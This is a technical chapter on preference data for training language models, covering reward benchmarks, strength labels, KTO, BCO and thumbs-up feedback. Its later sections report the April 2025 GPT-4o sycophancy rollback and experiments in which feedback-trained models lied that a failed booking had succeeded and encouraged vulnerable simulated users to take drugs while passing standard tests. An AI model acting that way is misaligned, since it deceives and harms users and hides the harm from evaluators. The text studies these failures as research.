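A reward model trained on the whole dataset did worse on RM-Bench, a test with subtler errors than RewardBench, than models trained on only part of it. It scored 78.5, compared with 79.9 for a model trained on the English parts and 82.4 for one trained on the multilingual part. The English model was much more biased toward longer answers than the multilingual one. It scored a concise correct answer above a concise wrong one 84.6 percent of the time, but only 59.8 percent of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the multilingual model, the figure fell only from 84.7 to 78.3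 percent.

### What became of the 94.1 score

NVIDIA's model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, ranking first among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. By May 2025, the best models scored above 95, and Wang and colleagues called the test "no longer relevant" for comparing top reward models. The test also contained clues unrelated to quality. For instance, correct and incorrect answers to the mathematics questions presented their results in different formats. On RM-Bench, NVIDIA's model scored only 70.7.

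*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, with mostly new prompts from real users. A reward model usually picks the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original test, and the best in the published results reached 84.1. That model had 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for NVIDIA's. A small part of the test uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the reward model strongly prefers one correct answer to another. Researchers were still using the test in mid-2026, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

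A high score on any of these tests doesn't guarantee that a reward model will help train a good language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results in training. Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 reward models and found that reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 on the new test worked about equally well. Some high-scoring reward models helped little because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

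NVIDIA's own results show the same problem. Training with the multilingual reward model, which scored 82.4 on RM-Bench, produced a language model that scored 69.8 on Arena-Hard. Training with the 2024 reward model, which scored 70.7 on RM-Bench, produced one that scored 80.7. The language model trained with the English reward model did best, scoring 87.0 on Arena-Hard.

### Whether strength labels are worth collecting

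The best argument for asking labellers how strongly they prefer an answer is that it helps identify reliable verdicts. Meta's final helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7 percent of "significantly better" verdicts on helpfulness but only 54.7 percent of "negligibly better or unsure" ones, and the labellers also agreed more often when the answers were clearly different. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" ones to test their models. NVIDIA's gain from the scaled loss, 92.7 against 91.5, is consistent with this, because the loss gives the least weight to the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

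The evidence for treating the grades as measurements is weaker. The raw kappa of 0.489 means labellers often disagreed, although it doesn't separate disagreement about strength from disagreement about the winner. The gains in training are also uneven. When NVIDIA trained language models with DPO, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored almost the same on Arena-Hard (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9).

Groups of labellers may also use the grades differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's labellers gave many verdicts of "better", while the merged verdicts in the multilingual part, which another company labelled, clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies trained their labellers differently or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older source, were easier. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where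 verdicts clustered around 0, and the programming prompts came from the same older source as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, the scaled loss gives more weight to people who use strong grades freely.

One labeller's "clear" preference may be another's "slight" one, so *ResponseRank* (2025) compares grades only within each labeller's work. About a third of the comparisons could not be matched with a differently graded one from the same labeller, so the strength of those preferences went unused.

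In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) keep equal steps between the grades but estimate for each prompt how sharply the loss should respond to them. With a correction for length, their method beat DPO 68 percent of the time on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts, according to a reward model. The method changes several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the strength labels contributed.

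Grading adds little to the cost, because a labeller who has read both answers and chosen one needs only a moment to say how much better it is. The larger expenses in HelpSteer2 were the three to five labellers per pair and the written reasons. A developer who pays for several labellers can also estimate the strength of a preference from how many agree, which *ResponseRank* uses as its main signal. Grades are therefore probably most useful when each pair has only one labeller, provided the developer uses them to separate clear verdicts from doubtful ones and does not assume that a grade of 3 means a preference three times as strong as a grade of 1.

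## KTO and training on good and bad labels alone

Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, trains a language model on answers that carry only a good or bad label. Each prompt needs just one answer, so a developer could in principle train on thumbs feedback with no comparisons and no reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *KTO* that the method matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But they got most of their labels from comparisons, by marking the winner good and the loser bad. In later tests, KTO has sometimes done better than DPO and sometimes worse.

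KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain gains and losses. People judge an outcome against a reference point, respond less to each additional gain or loss, and mind a loss more than an equal gain. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with money, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

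### The KTO loss

For a single labelled answer, the loss is

$$\text{good: } \lambda_{\text{good}}\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z))] \qquad\qquad \text{bad: } \lambda_{\text{bad}}\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))]$$

The implied reward r is the logarithm of p_new/p_old, as in DPO. If r is 10 for a good answer of 100 tokens, the whole answer is about 22,000 times as likely as before, but each token is on average only 10.5 percent more likely.

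The reference point z is the average implied reward of the answers the model would currently write. If z is 4 and β is 0.1, the good answer's r is 6 above z. σ(0.6) is 0.65, so the loss is 0.35 with a weight of 1. A bad answer with the same r and weight would have a loss of 0.65. Both losses start at 0.5, because r and z start at 0.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point discourages crude solutions. If training made every answer more likely to the same degree, z would also rise to 10 and the loss would return to 0.5, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good answer from others.

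Calculating z exactly would require generating new text with the model at every training step, which is slow. The researchers instead estimate z by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with 0. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

KTO replaces Kahneman and Tversky's curve, which caused numerical problems in training, with the logistic function σ. This function is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides, so the model learns little from extreme examples. Without β and the weights, the gradient is 0.25 when r equals z, but only 0.018 for a good answer that the model has made much less likely, with β(r − z) at −4. If the loss used the logarithm of σ, as DPO's does, the gradient there would be 0.98. A label that conflicts strongly with what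 the model has learned so far therefore has almost no effect in KTO. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also means the model learns little from correct labels on answers that are hard to learn.

### Weights for good and bad examples

Users of a product may give many more labels of one kind than the other. The weights λ correct for this. If n_good and n_bad are the numbers of examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

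$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_{\text{good}}\, n_{\text{good}}}{\lambda_{\text{bad}}\, n_{\text{bad}}} \le 1.5$$

If a dataset has 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, and each bad answer has a weight of 1, the bad answers have a total weight of 10,000. The good answers then need a total weight between 10,000 and 15,000, or 10 to 15 each. With four good answers for each bad one, the developer could leave the good weight at 1 and set the bad weight between 2.7 and 4.

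The range comes from trial and error. On a mixture of three datasets, a 4 to 3 ratio of total weight in favour of the good examples worked best, while on UltraFeedback equal totals worked best. The researchers suggest giving bad examples the larger total when avoiding harm matters most, as in reducing toxic text.

These settings don't reproduce the human tendency to mind losses more than gains, because the default weights are equal and bad examples never outweigh good ones within the recommended range. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. The case for KTO therefore depends on its results rather than its origin in psychology.

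Weights also can't replace missing labels, because a thousand good answers with a weight of 13 are still a thousand examples. When trained on good answers alone, KTO did about as well as simple imitation of those answers.

### Results from 1 to 30 billion parameters

The paper's first tests suggested that binary labels might be enough. The researchers used a simplified form of reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for every winning answer and −1 for every losing one. This method did as well as DPO on six of seven models and worse only on the largest.

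They then tested KTO on the same seven models, four from the Pythia family and three from Meta's first Llama family, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the models had first learned from sample answers, KTO was about as good as DPO at every size. Without that first stage, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, two of them by a statistically significant margin. DPO's answers became much longer in this case, and some continued into invented conversations. On the Pythia models, the two methods did not differ significantly.

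Matching DPO on the smaller models is a modest achievement, because up to 7 billion parameters DPO hardly improved on imitation of sample answers.

The largest gain came from a separate experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr and the UltraFeedback data. The table shows scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), MMLU (general knowledge), TyDi QA (questions in several languages) and AlpacaEval 2.

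| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | TyDi QA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with the logarithm of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, so the test probably had 200 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the 13.5-point lead, but it could easily explain the difference between 53.5 and 50.0.

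The version in the last row used the same good and bad labels as KTO, but its loss did not flatten out for answers on the wrong side of the reference point. Its scores were close to DPO's, so KTO's advantage seems to come mainly from its neglect of extreme examples, not from any superiority of binary labels. The advantage also depends on the weights, since doubling the weight of good answers when there were equal numbers of good and bad ones lowered the GSM8K score to 43.0.

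### Labels made from comparisons

In these experiments, a good label usually meant that an answer had won a comparison, and a bad label that it had lost one. Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down judge each answer on its own. Suppose a developer turns two comparisons among the egg answers, A against B and C against D, into good and bad labels. The correct but terse B gets a bad label because it lost to A, and the unhelpful C ("It depends on the egg") gets a good one because it beat D. A labeller judging each answer alone gave B and C the opposite labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their method of converting comparisons into labels naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

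After the comparisons were split, every good example still had a bad counterpart for the same prompt, so KTO might also have benefited from the contrast between them. To test this, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant's data with only one answer per prompt, which removed 72 percent of the training examples. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the reference answers 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for KTO on all the data and 60.0 percent for DPO.

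This shows that KTO can work without pairs in the training data, but the figures' margins of error, nearly 4 points, are too large to show that KTO is better than DPO. Human judges found a clearer difference between the models trained on all the data, with win rates of 72.9 percent for KTO and 62.1 percent for DPO, each based on 214 comparisons.

The one-answer runs only partly address the objection. Each answer's rival was removed from the training data, but OpenAssistant's volunteers had seen it when they ranked the answers. The labels therefore did not depend on each volunteer's own threshold for approval, whereas labels from real thumbs would. Real users also choose which answers to react to, while the volunteers ranked whatever the website gave them.

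A further test imitated the imbalance of product data. The researchers discarded 90 percent of the good examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and kept all the bad ones. They gave each remaining good answer a weight of 13.33, so the total weights of good and bad answers were again in a ratio of 4 to 3. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of comparisons. This is further evidence that KTO doesn't need pairs, because most bad answers no longer had a winning counterpart. But the researchers discarded good examples at random, so the test didn't imitate the non-random way users withhold ratings.

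### Contradictory labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why KTO might do better on noisy data. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b, and a share p of labellers prefers a, where p is more than one half. DPO's loss is lowest when

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{new}}(b)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \times \frac{p_{\text{old}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(b)}$$

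If 60% of labellers prefer a to b and β is 0.1, the first factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, so DPO can multiply the odds of a by at most 58. If the starting model were 100 times as likely to give b as a, the trained model would still be 1.7 times as likely to give b, even though most labellers preferred a. The table shows how many times as likely as a b must be in the starting model for b to remain the more likely answer after training.

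| Split | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60 to 40 | 58 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 70 to 30 | 4,800 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |

In long texts, a small difference per token is enough to produce odds of 58 to 1. If both answers have 100 tokens, the tokens of b only have to be about 4 percent more likely on average than those of a.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that each KTO update with equal weights raises the likelihood of the majority's answer relative to the other. In the 2026 revision of the paper, this claim is about the direction of an update, while the claim about DPO is about its final result. DPO's updates also favour the majority until the odds have changed by a factor of 58. At that point the two scores differ by 0.41, which predicts a 60 to 40 vote. The DPO model has then fitted the labels correctly and stayed close to its starting point, as DPO is designed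 to do.

KTO has no such stopping point in this example. Its updates keep favouring a with a strength proportional to 2p − 1, which is 0.2 for a 60 to 40 split and 0.8 for a 90 to 10 split. This is useful if the minority made a mistake, but if they have different tastes, KTO gradually gives up their preferred answer. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. The proof requires equal weights, so it doesn't cover the unequal weights KTO needs for unbalanced data.

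Based on this analysis, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the labels are already binary, especially if good and bad labels are unequal in number. They expect DPO to work better on comparisons with few mistakes and contradictions, because KTO may fail to learn from difficult examples. A lower β and more passes through the data reduce that risk. They believe most public datasets are noisy enough to favour KTO.

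### Binary classifier optimization

A simpler way to use binary labels is to train the language model as a classifier that tells good answers from bad ones. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, developed this idea into a method called BCO. With s as DPO's score for an answer, the loss is

$$\text{good: } -\log \sigma(s - \delta) \qquad\qquad \text{bad: } -\log \sigma(\delta - s)$$

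where δ is halfway between the average score of the good answers and that of the bad ones.

Jung and colleagues prove that for any winner and loser, the sum of these two losses is greater than DPO's loss for the pair. Lowering the classifier's loss therefore lowers a ceiling on DPO's loss. If the winner scores 2 and the loser scores 1, DPO's loss is 0.31. With δ at 0, the classifier's losses add up to 1.44, because the loser scores above the threshold. With δ at 1.5, halfway between the scores, they add up to 0.95, a tighter ceiling. The researchers note that a lower ceiling doesn't guarantee a lower DPO loss. Also, a single δ can't be halfway between the two answers' scores for every prompt.

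Jung and colleagues tested the methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two datasets of comparisons, KTO did better than simply training the model to imitate the chosen answers but generally did worse than DPO, while BCO was about as good as DPO. During one KTO run, the reference point quickly fell to 0 and stayed there. They blame the rule that replaces negative values with 0, which they say holds the model too close to its starting point.

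Their setup may have contributed. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect z to fall towards 0 when the model has already learned to imitate the good answers, as it had here. They also find that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's, but Jung and colleagues used the same rate for both. However, most of the original KTO experiments also used the same rate for both, and KTO did well in them.

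A third experiment used labels closer to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Jung and colleagues converted HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings into binary labels, counting 4, the highest rating, as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down, so both answers to a prompt could now be labeled bad. They trained DPO on the 7,221 comparisons implied by the ratings, and the other methods on the same 14,442 answers with binary labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones.

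The researchers also trained two models that had already been trained on feedback. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and their win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Training on HelpSteer2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
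| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is only 2 to 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each figure. Still, these results are better evidence for binary labels than results from split comparisons, because a label based on a rating threshold reflects whether an answer is good enough.

These results are weaker evidence against KTO. Only 39 percent of the labels were thumbs up, so KTO's rule would give each good answer 1.6 to 2.4 times the weight of a bad one. Jung and colleagues report doing the reverse, giving each bad answer 1.58 times the weight of a good one. Unless this is a misprint, the bad answers had 2.5 times the total weight of the good ones. For BCO, the researchers corrected the imbalance in the right direction by repeating good examples. They name the lack of public test data with real binary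 labels as their main limitation.

### Reward models as classifiers

The same idea works for a separate reward model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, labeled every winner 1 and every loser 0, trained a classifier on the individual answers, and used its output as a score. They argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so it doesn't need accurate probabilities for each comparison.

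They compared such classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs. Existing reward models supplied the labels, and the researchers added errors, mostly between answers of similar quality. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 answers to each new prompt. The classifiers generally did better and lost less accuracy as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

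If every comparison had a right answer, InstructGPT's agreement rate implies that about 16 percent of its labels were wrong. That would put ordinary human data in the range where classifiers did better. But people's errors are not random in the same way as those Sun and colleagues studied, and a shared preference for long answers would bias both kinds of model.

Their classifiers also learned from relative rather than absolute judgements, because an answer's label depended on the answer it was compared with. The classifier therefore estimated how often an answer would beat a typical one. Sun and colleagues also compared answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models, especially when the answers to a single prompt were very similar. These comparisons connect the scores of answers to different prompts, which comparisons within a single prompt can't do.

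### Later comparisons with DPO

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful evidence against judging answers one at a time. It compares four losses that depend on the difference between two answers' scores, including DPO's, with four that treat each answer separately, and tunes every method over the same range of settings. KTO was not tested, but one of the losses that treat answers separately, APO-Zero, has the same formula as KTO with equal weights and a reference point fixed at 0.

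After training on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard with the four pairwise losses, and between 13.5 and 17.3 with the others, of which APO-Zero was the best. The pairwise losses also beat the others with Mistral-7B. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts with a smaller model, nearly all the methods won more than 90 percent of the time, and APO-Zero won most often.

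Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses for single answers use up some of the model's capacity on the general level of scores for each prompt, while pairwise losses affect only the differences between scores. This drawback may be particular to labels made by splitting comparisons, because each prompt then has one winner and one loser, and the general level of its scores has no meaning. If users had approved of both answers to one prompt and neither answer to another, the level would be worth learning.

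Other results are mixed, and which method does better can depend on the model's earlier training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained a Llama model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles. When the model had first been trained on Reddit summaries alone, its news summaries beat the reference summaries 51 percent of the time with KTO and 38 percent with DPO. When it had first been trained on both Reddit and news summaries, the figures were 55 percent with KTO and 69 percent with DPO.

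KTO is still used for tasks where good and bad are clearly defined. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter agents to answer difficult questions by searching the web. They marked a search as good if it was complete and its answer agreed with the evidence, and as bad if, for example, it ended in a wrong answer, ran out of time or continued long after the agent had found enough. KTO produced a better model than DPO from the same pool of searches. The researchers caution that the two methods received the data in different forms, so the experiment compared whole training recipes. The labels also came from checks on answers and evidence, not from users' opinions.

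### Other people's writing as bad examples

Binary labels can be assigned without anyone judging the texts. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to a user by treating that user's past texts as good and other people's as bad. These texts can't be paired for ordinary comparisons because different people rarely write in response to the same prompt.

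The obvious difficulty is that other people's texts are not really bad. They share grammar, useful content and many stylistic habits with the user's, and a model that learned to avoid them all would write worse. Ma and colleagues therefore treat them as a mixture, in which a share α would suit the user as well. If L_others is the average loss from calling other people's texts bad, and L_own is the average loss from calling the user's own texts bad, then the estimated loss on the unsuitable texts is

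$$\frac{L_{\text{others}} - \alpha L_{\text{own}}}{1 - \alpha}$$

For example, if α is 0.5, L_others is 0.9 and L_own is 1.2, the estimate is 0.6. Training uses this estimate in place of L_others, or 0 if the estimate is negative. Because other people's texts far outnumber the user's, BCO's threshold could drift towards the larger group, so Ma and colleagues keep separate running averages of the two groups' scores.

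The method consistently beat the alternatives, including KTO and BCO without the correction, on five writing tasks such as headlines and reviews. The scores measured word overlap with what the user had written, so they reward imitation and are weak evidence of whether the user would like the text.

The same correction might suit product data in which most answers have no label, such as Meta's messages without hearts. Treating these messages as a mixture of liked and disliked ones would be more accurate than counting them all as bad, which is what Han and colleagues did. A developer would still have to estimate α, and the answers with hearts would have to be typical of all the answers users liked. This last condition is doubtful, since Meta's users seldom gave hearts to refusals.

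## ChatGPT users' thumbs and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later named this signal as one of several probable causes. Comparisons by paid labellers also reward agreement to some extent, so thumbs ratings can't be the whole explanation.

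### The added reward signal

Most of what outsiders know about the training comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each.

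The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, and the additional signal from thumbs. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably added to the shift towards sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

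A simple example shows how an added signal can have this effect. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

$$r = (1 - w)\, r_{\text{primary}} + w\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where w is the weight of the thumbs signal. The primary signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 5 points higher. With w at 0.2, the frank answer leads by 1.4 points. With w at 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The order changes at 0.375, although neither signal has changed its verdict.

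OpenAI did not disclose how much weight it gave thumbs or how it turned them into scores, and it published no test of the update without the thumbs signal. Its "early assessment" was that several changes may have contributed. Some later summaries are more definite. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, did blame too much focus on short-term feedback, but its second described thumbs as only one part of the problem.

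### Tests, launch and rollback

The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. Users' thumbs, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use suggested that they liked the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

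Thumbs therefore influenced the update twice, first in training and then in the decision to release it. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have become worse. The side-by-side choices evidently did not raise enough concern to stop the launch. OpenAI did not publish separate results for each measure, so it is unclear whether users preferred the new answers when they could see an alternative.

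OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

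OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates before release. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. In its first account, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, with more weight on long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

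### How a thumb differs from a paid comparison

A thumb from a ChatGPT user differs from a paid labeller's comparison in more than format.

| | User's thumb | Paid labeller's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The person who asked, if they choose to click | A hired worker, often judging answers to someone else's prompt |
| When | In the middle of their own task | During time set aside for judging |
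| Instructions | Usually none | Written guidelines, often with training |
| Weight in training | One signal among several in the April update | Often the main signal, as for InstructGPT |

A developer can change any of these without changing the format. OpenAI already asks users for comparisons in its A/B tests, and it could pay trained labellers to mark single answers as good or bad. Paid labellers normally judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, which narrows the difference in timing.

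Someone who clicks a thumb has usually seen only one answer, so a flattering reply does not have to compete with a frank one, as it could in a ranking. Comparing the two directly would help only if people preferred the frank reply.

### Agreement in comparison data

Comparisons reward agreement too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. The researchers labelled the answers with features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then trained a simple model to predict from these features which answer the labeller preferred. It was right 71.3 percent of the time on new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthful answers were also more likely to win, so agreement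 could help an answer even if labellers did not prefer flattery to honesty.

HH-RLHF is an unusual test of paid labelling, however, because the labellers held the conversations themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this makes them more like users. A labeller who reads a stranger's prompt has less reason to enjoy an answer that agrees with it. The result therefore shows that comparisons do not remove the bias, but not how much the bias would shrink if other people did the judging.

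More recent evidence also suggests a modest effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and a third dataset, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for flattery is a reasonable preference for answers that agree with users when they are right.

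People also rate a frank assistant lower when they have no alternative to compare it with. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. Half the participants discussed policy questions with their version, and the others asked it for comments on emails they had written.

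Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time under this pressure, the ordinary version 59.6 percent and the most agreeable version 8.7 percent. But participants had little chance to notice this difference, because their tasks involved opinions and emails. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

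In this study, disagreement lowered approval, but the strongly agreeable version did not receive significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. The ordinary model was already fairly agreeable, sharing the user's stated view 71.7 percent of the time on one set of questions.

### Training on users' approval

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on thumbs from simulated users. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they collected the conversations with the best and worst feedback and trained the model on them with KTO.

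In one task, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them.

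The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible in this way. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour among the susceptible users and treated the rest properly. It could gain approval from both groups because it could use the conversation to distinguish them. The effect also appeared when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible.

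This kind of failure doesn't show up in an average. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Adding safety data, even as three quarters of the training mix, improved the test scores but did little to prevent the harmful behaviour. Using an AI judge to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

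These experiments used simulated users that the researchers designed to reward harmful answers. They show what training can do with such feedback, but they don't measure how many ChatGPT users would give it. They do identify a risk that depends on who judges the answers. A model normally has no information about the paid labeller who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among labellers. A user reveals much more during a conversation, whether the product collects thumbs or comparisons.

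Training on real users' reactions had milder side effects at Meta. Han and colleagues' model gave less helpful and less safe answers when the heart score had its heaviest weight. Every version they trained used the same source and format of feedback, so the comparison supports OpenAI's view that weight matters. Meta also had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which did not fully prevent the problem.

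### Who clicks

Very few users give explicit feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured the rate among 372 Google software developers who used the company's coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent, and at least one turn in 2 percent of conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5 to 5 percent for deployed products. These figures may count different things, such as turns or conversations, and at Google the rate for conversations was more than three times the rate for turns.

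A low rate would matter less if the people who clicked were a random sample, because ChatGPT has so many users that even a small share would produce a great deal of data. But satisfaction itself affects who clicks. Suppose a share q of users are satisfied with an answer, and dissatisfied users are κ times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The share of thumbs up is then

$$\frac{q}{q + \kappa(1 - q)}$$

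If 80 percent of users are satisfied and κ is 5, only 44 percent of the thumbs are up. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* simulated values of κ up to 10, at which only 29 percent would be up.

This bias is fairly harmless if κ is the same for every answer. It divides the odds of a thumbs up by κ, which lowers every answer's score by log κ and leaves their order unchanged. The developer can still tell which answers users liked more, but not how many users were satisfied.

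The order of two answers by approval rate can change when the answers themselves affect who clicks. Suppose a frank answer satisfies 700 of 1,000 users and a flattering one satisfies 600 of another 1,000. If 3 percent of the satisfied users who were flattered click, and 1 percent of all other users do, the frank answer gets 7 thumbs up and 3 down, while the flattering one gets 18 up and 4 down. The flattering answer then has an approval rate of 82 percent, against 70 percent for the frank one, although it satisfied fewer users, and more data would not correct this error.

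The mix of people who click can also change over time. Once a model makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people click to complain about them, and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the feedback. A developer therefore can't be sure that a rising approval rate means better answers.

### What users think they are rating

Users often have only two icons for rating an answer, without the guidelines that usually tell paid labellers what a good answer is. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint project with the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 40 products with AI features and found feedback tools in 32. Users were almost always asked for negative feedback, but were asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some products accepted only negative feedback in their mobile version but accepted both kinds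 on the web.

The researchers also tested designs with 13 eBay users. Even when a feature produced a single item, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs below it applied to that item or the whole feature. When an answer combined text with product recommendations, they interpreted the thumbs in even more ways. A text label made the thumbs easier to notice, and some participants thought it could clarify what they were rating.

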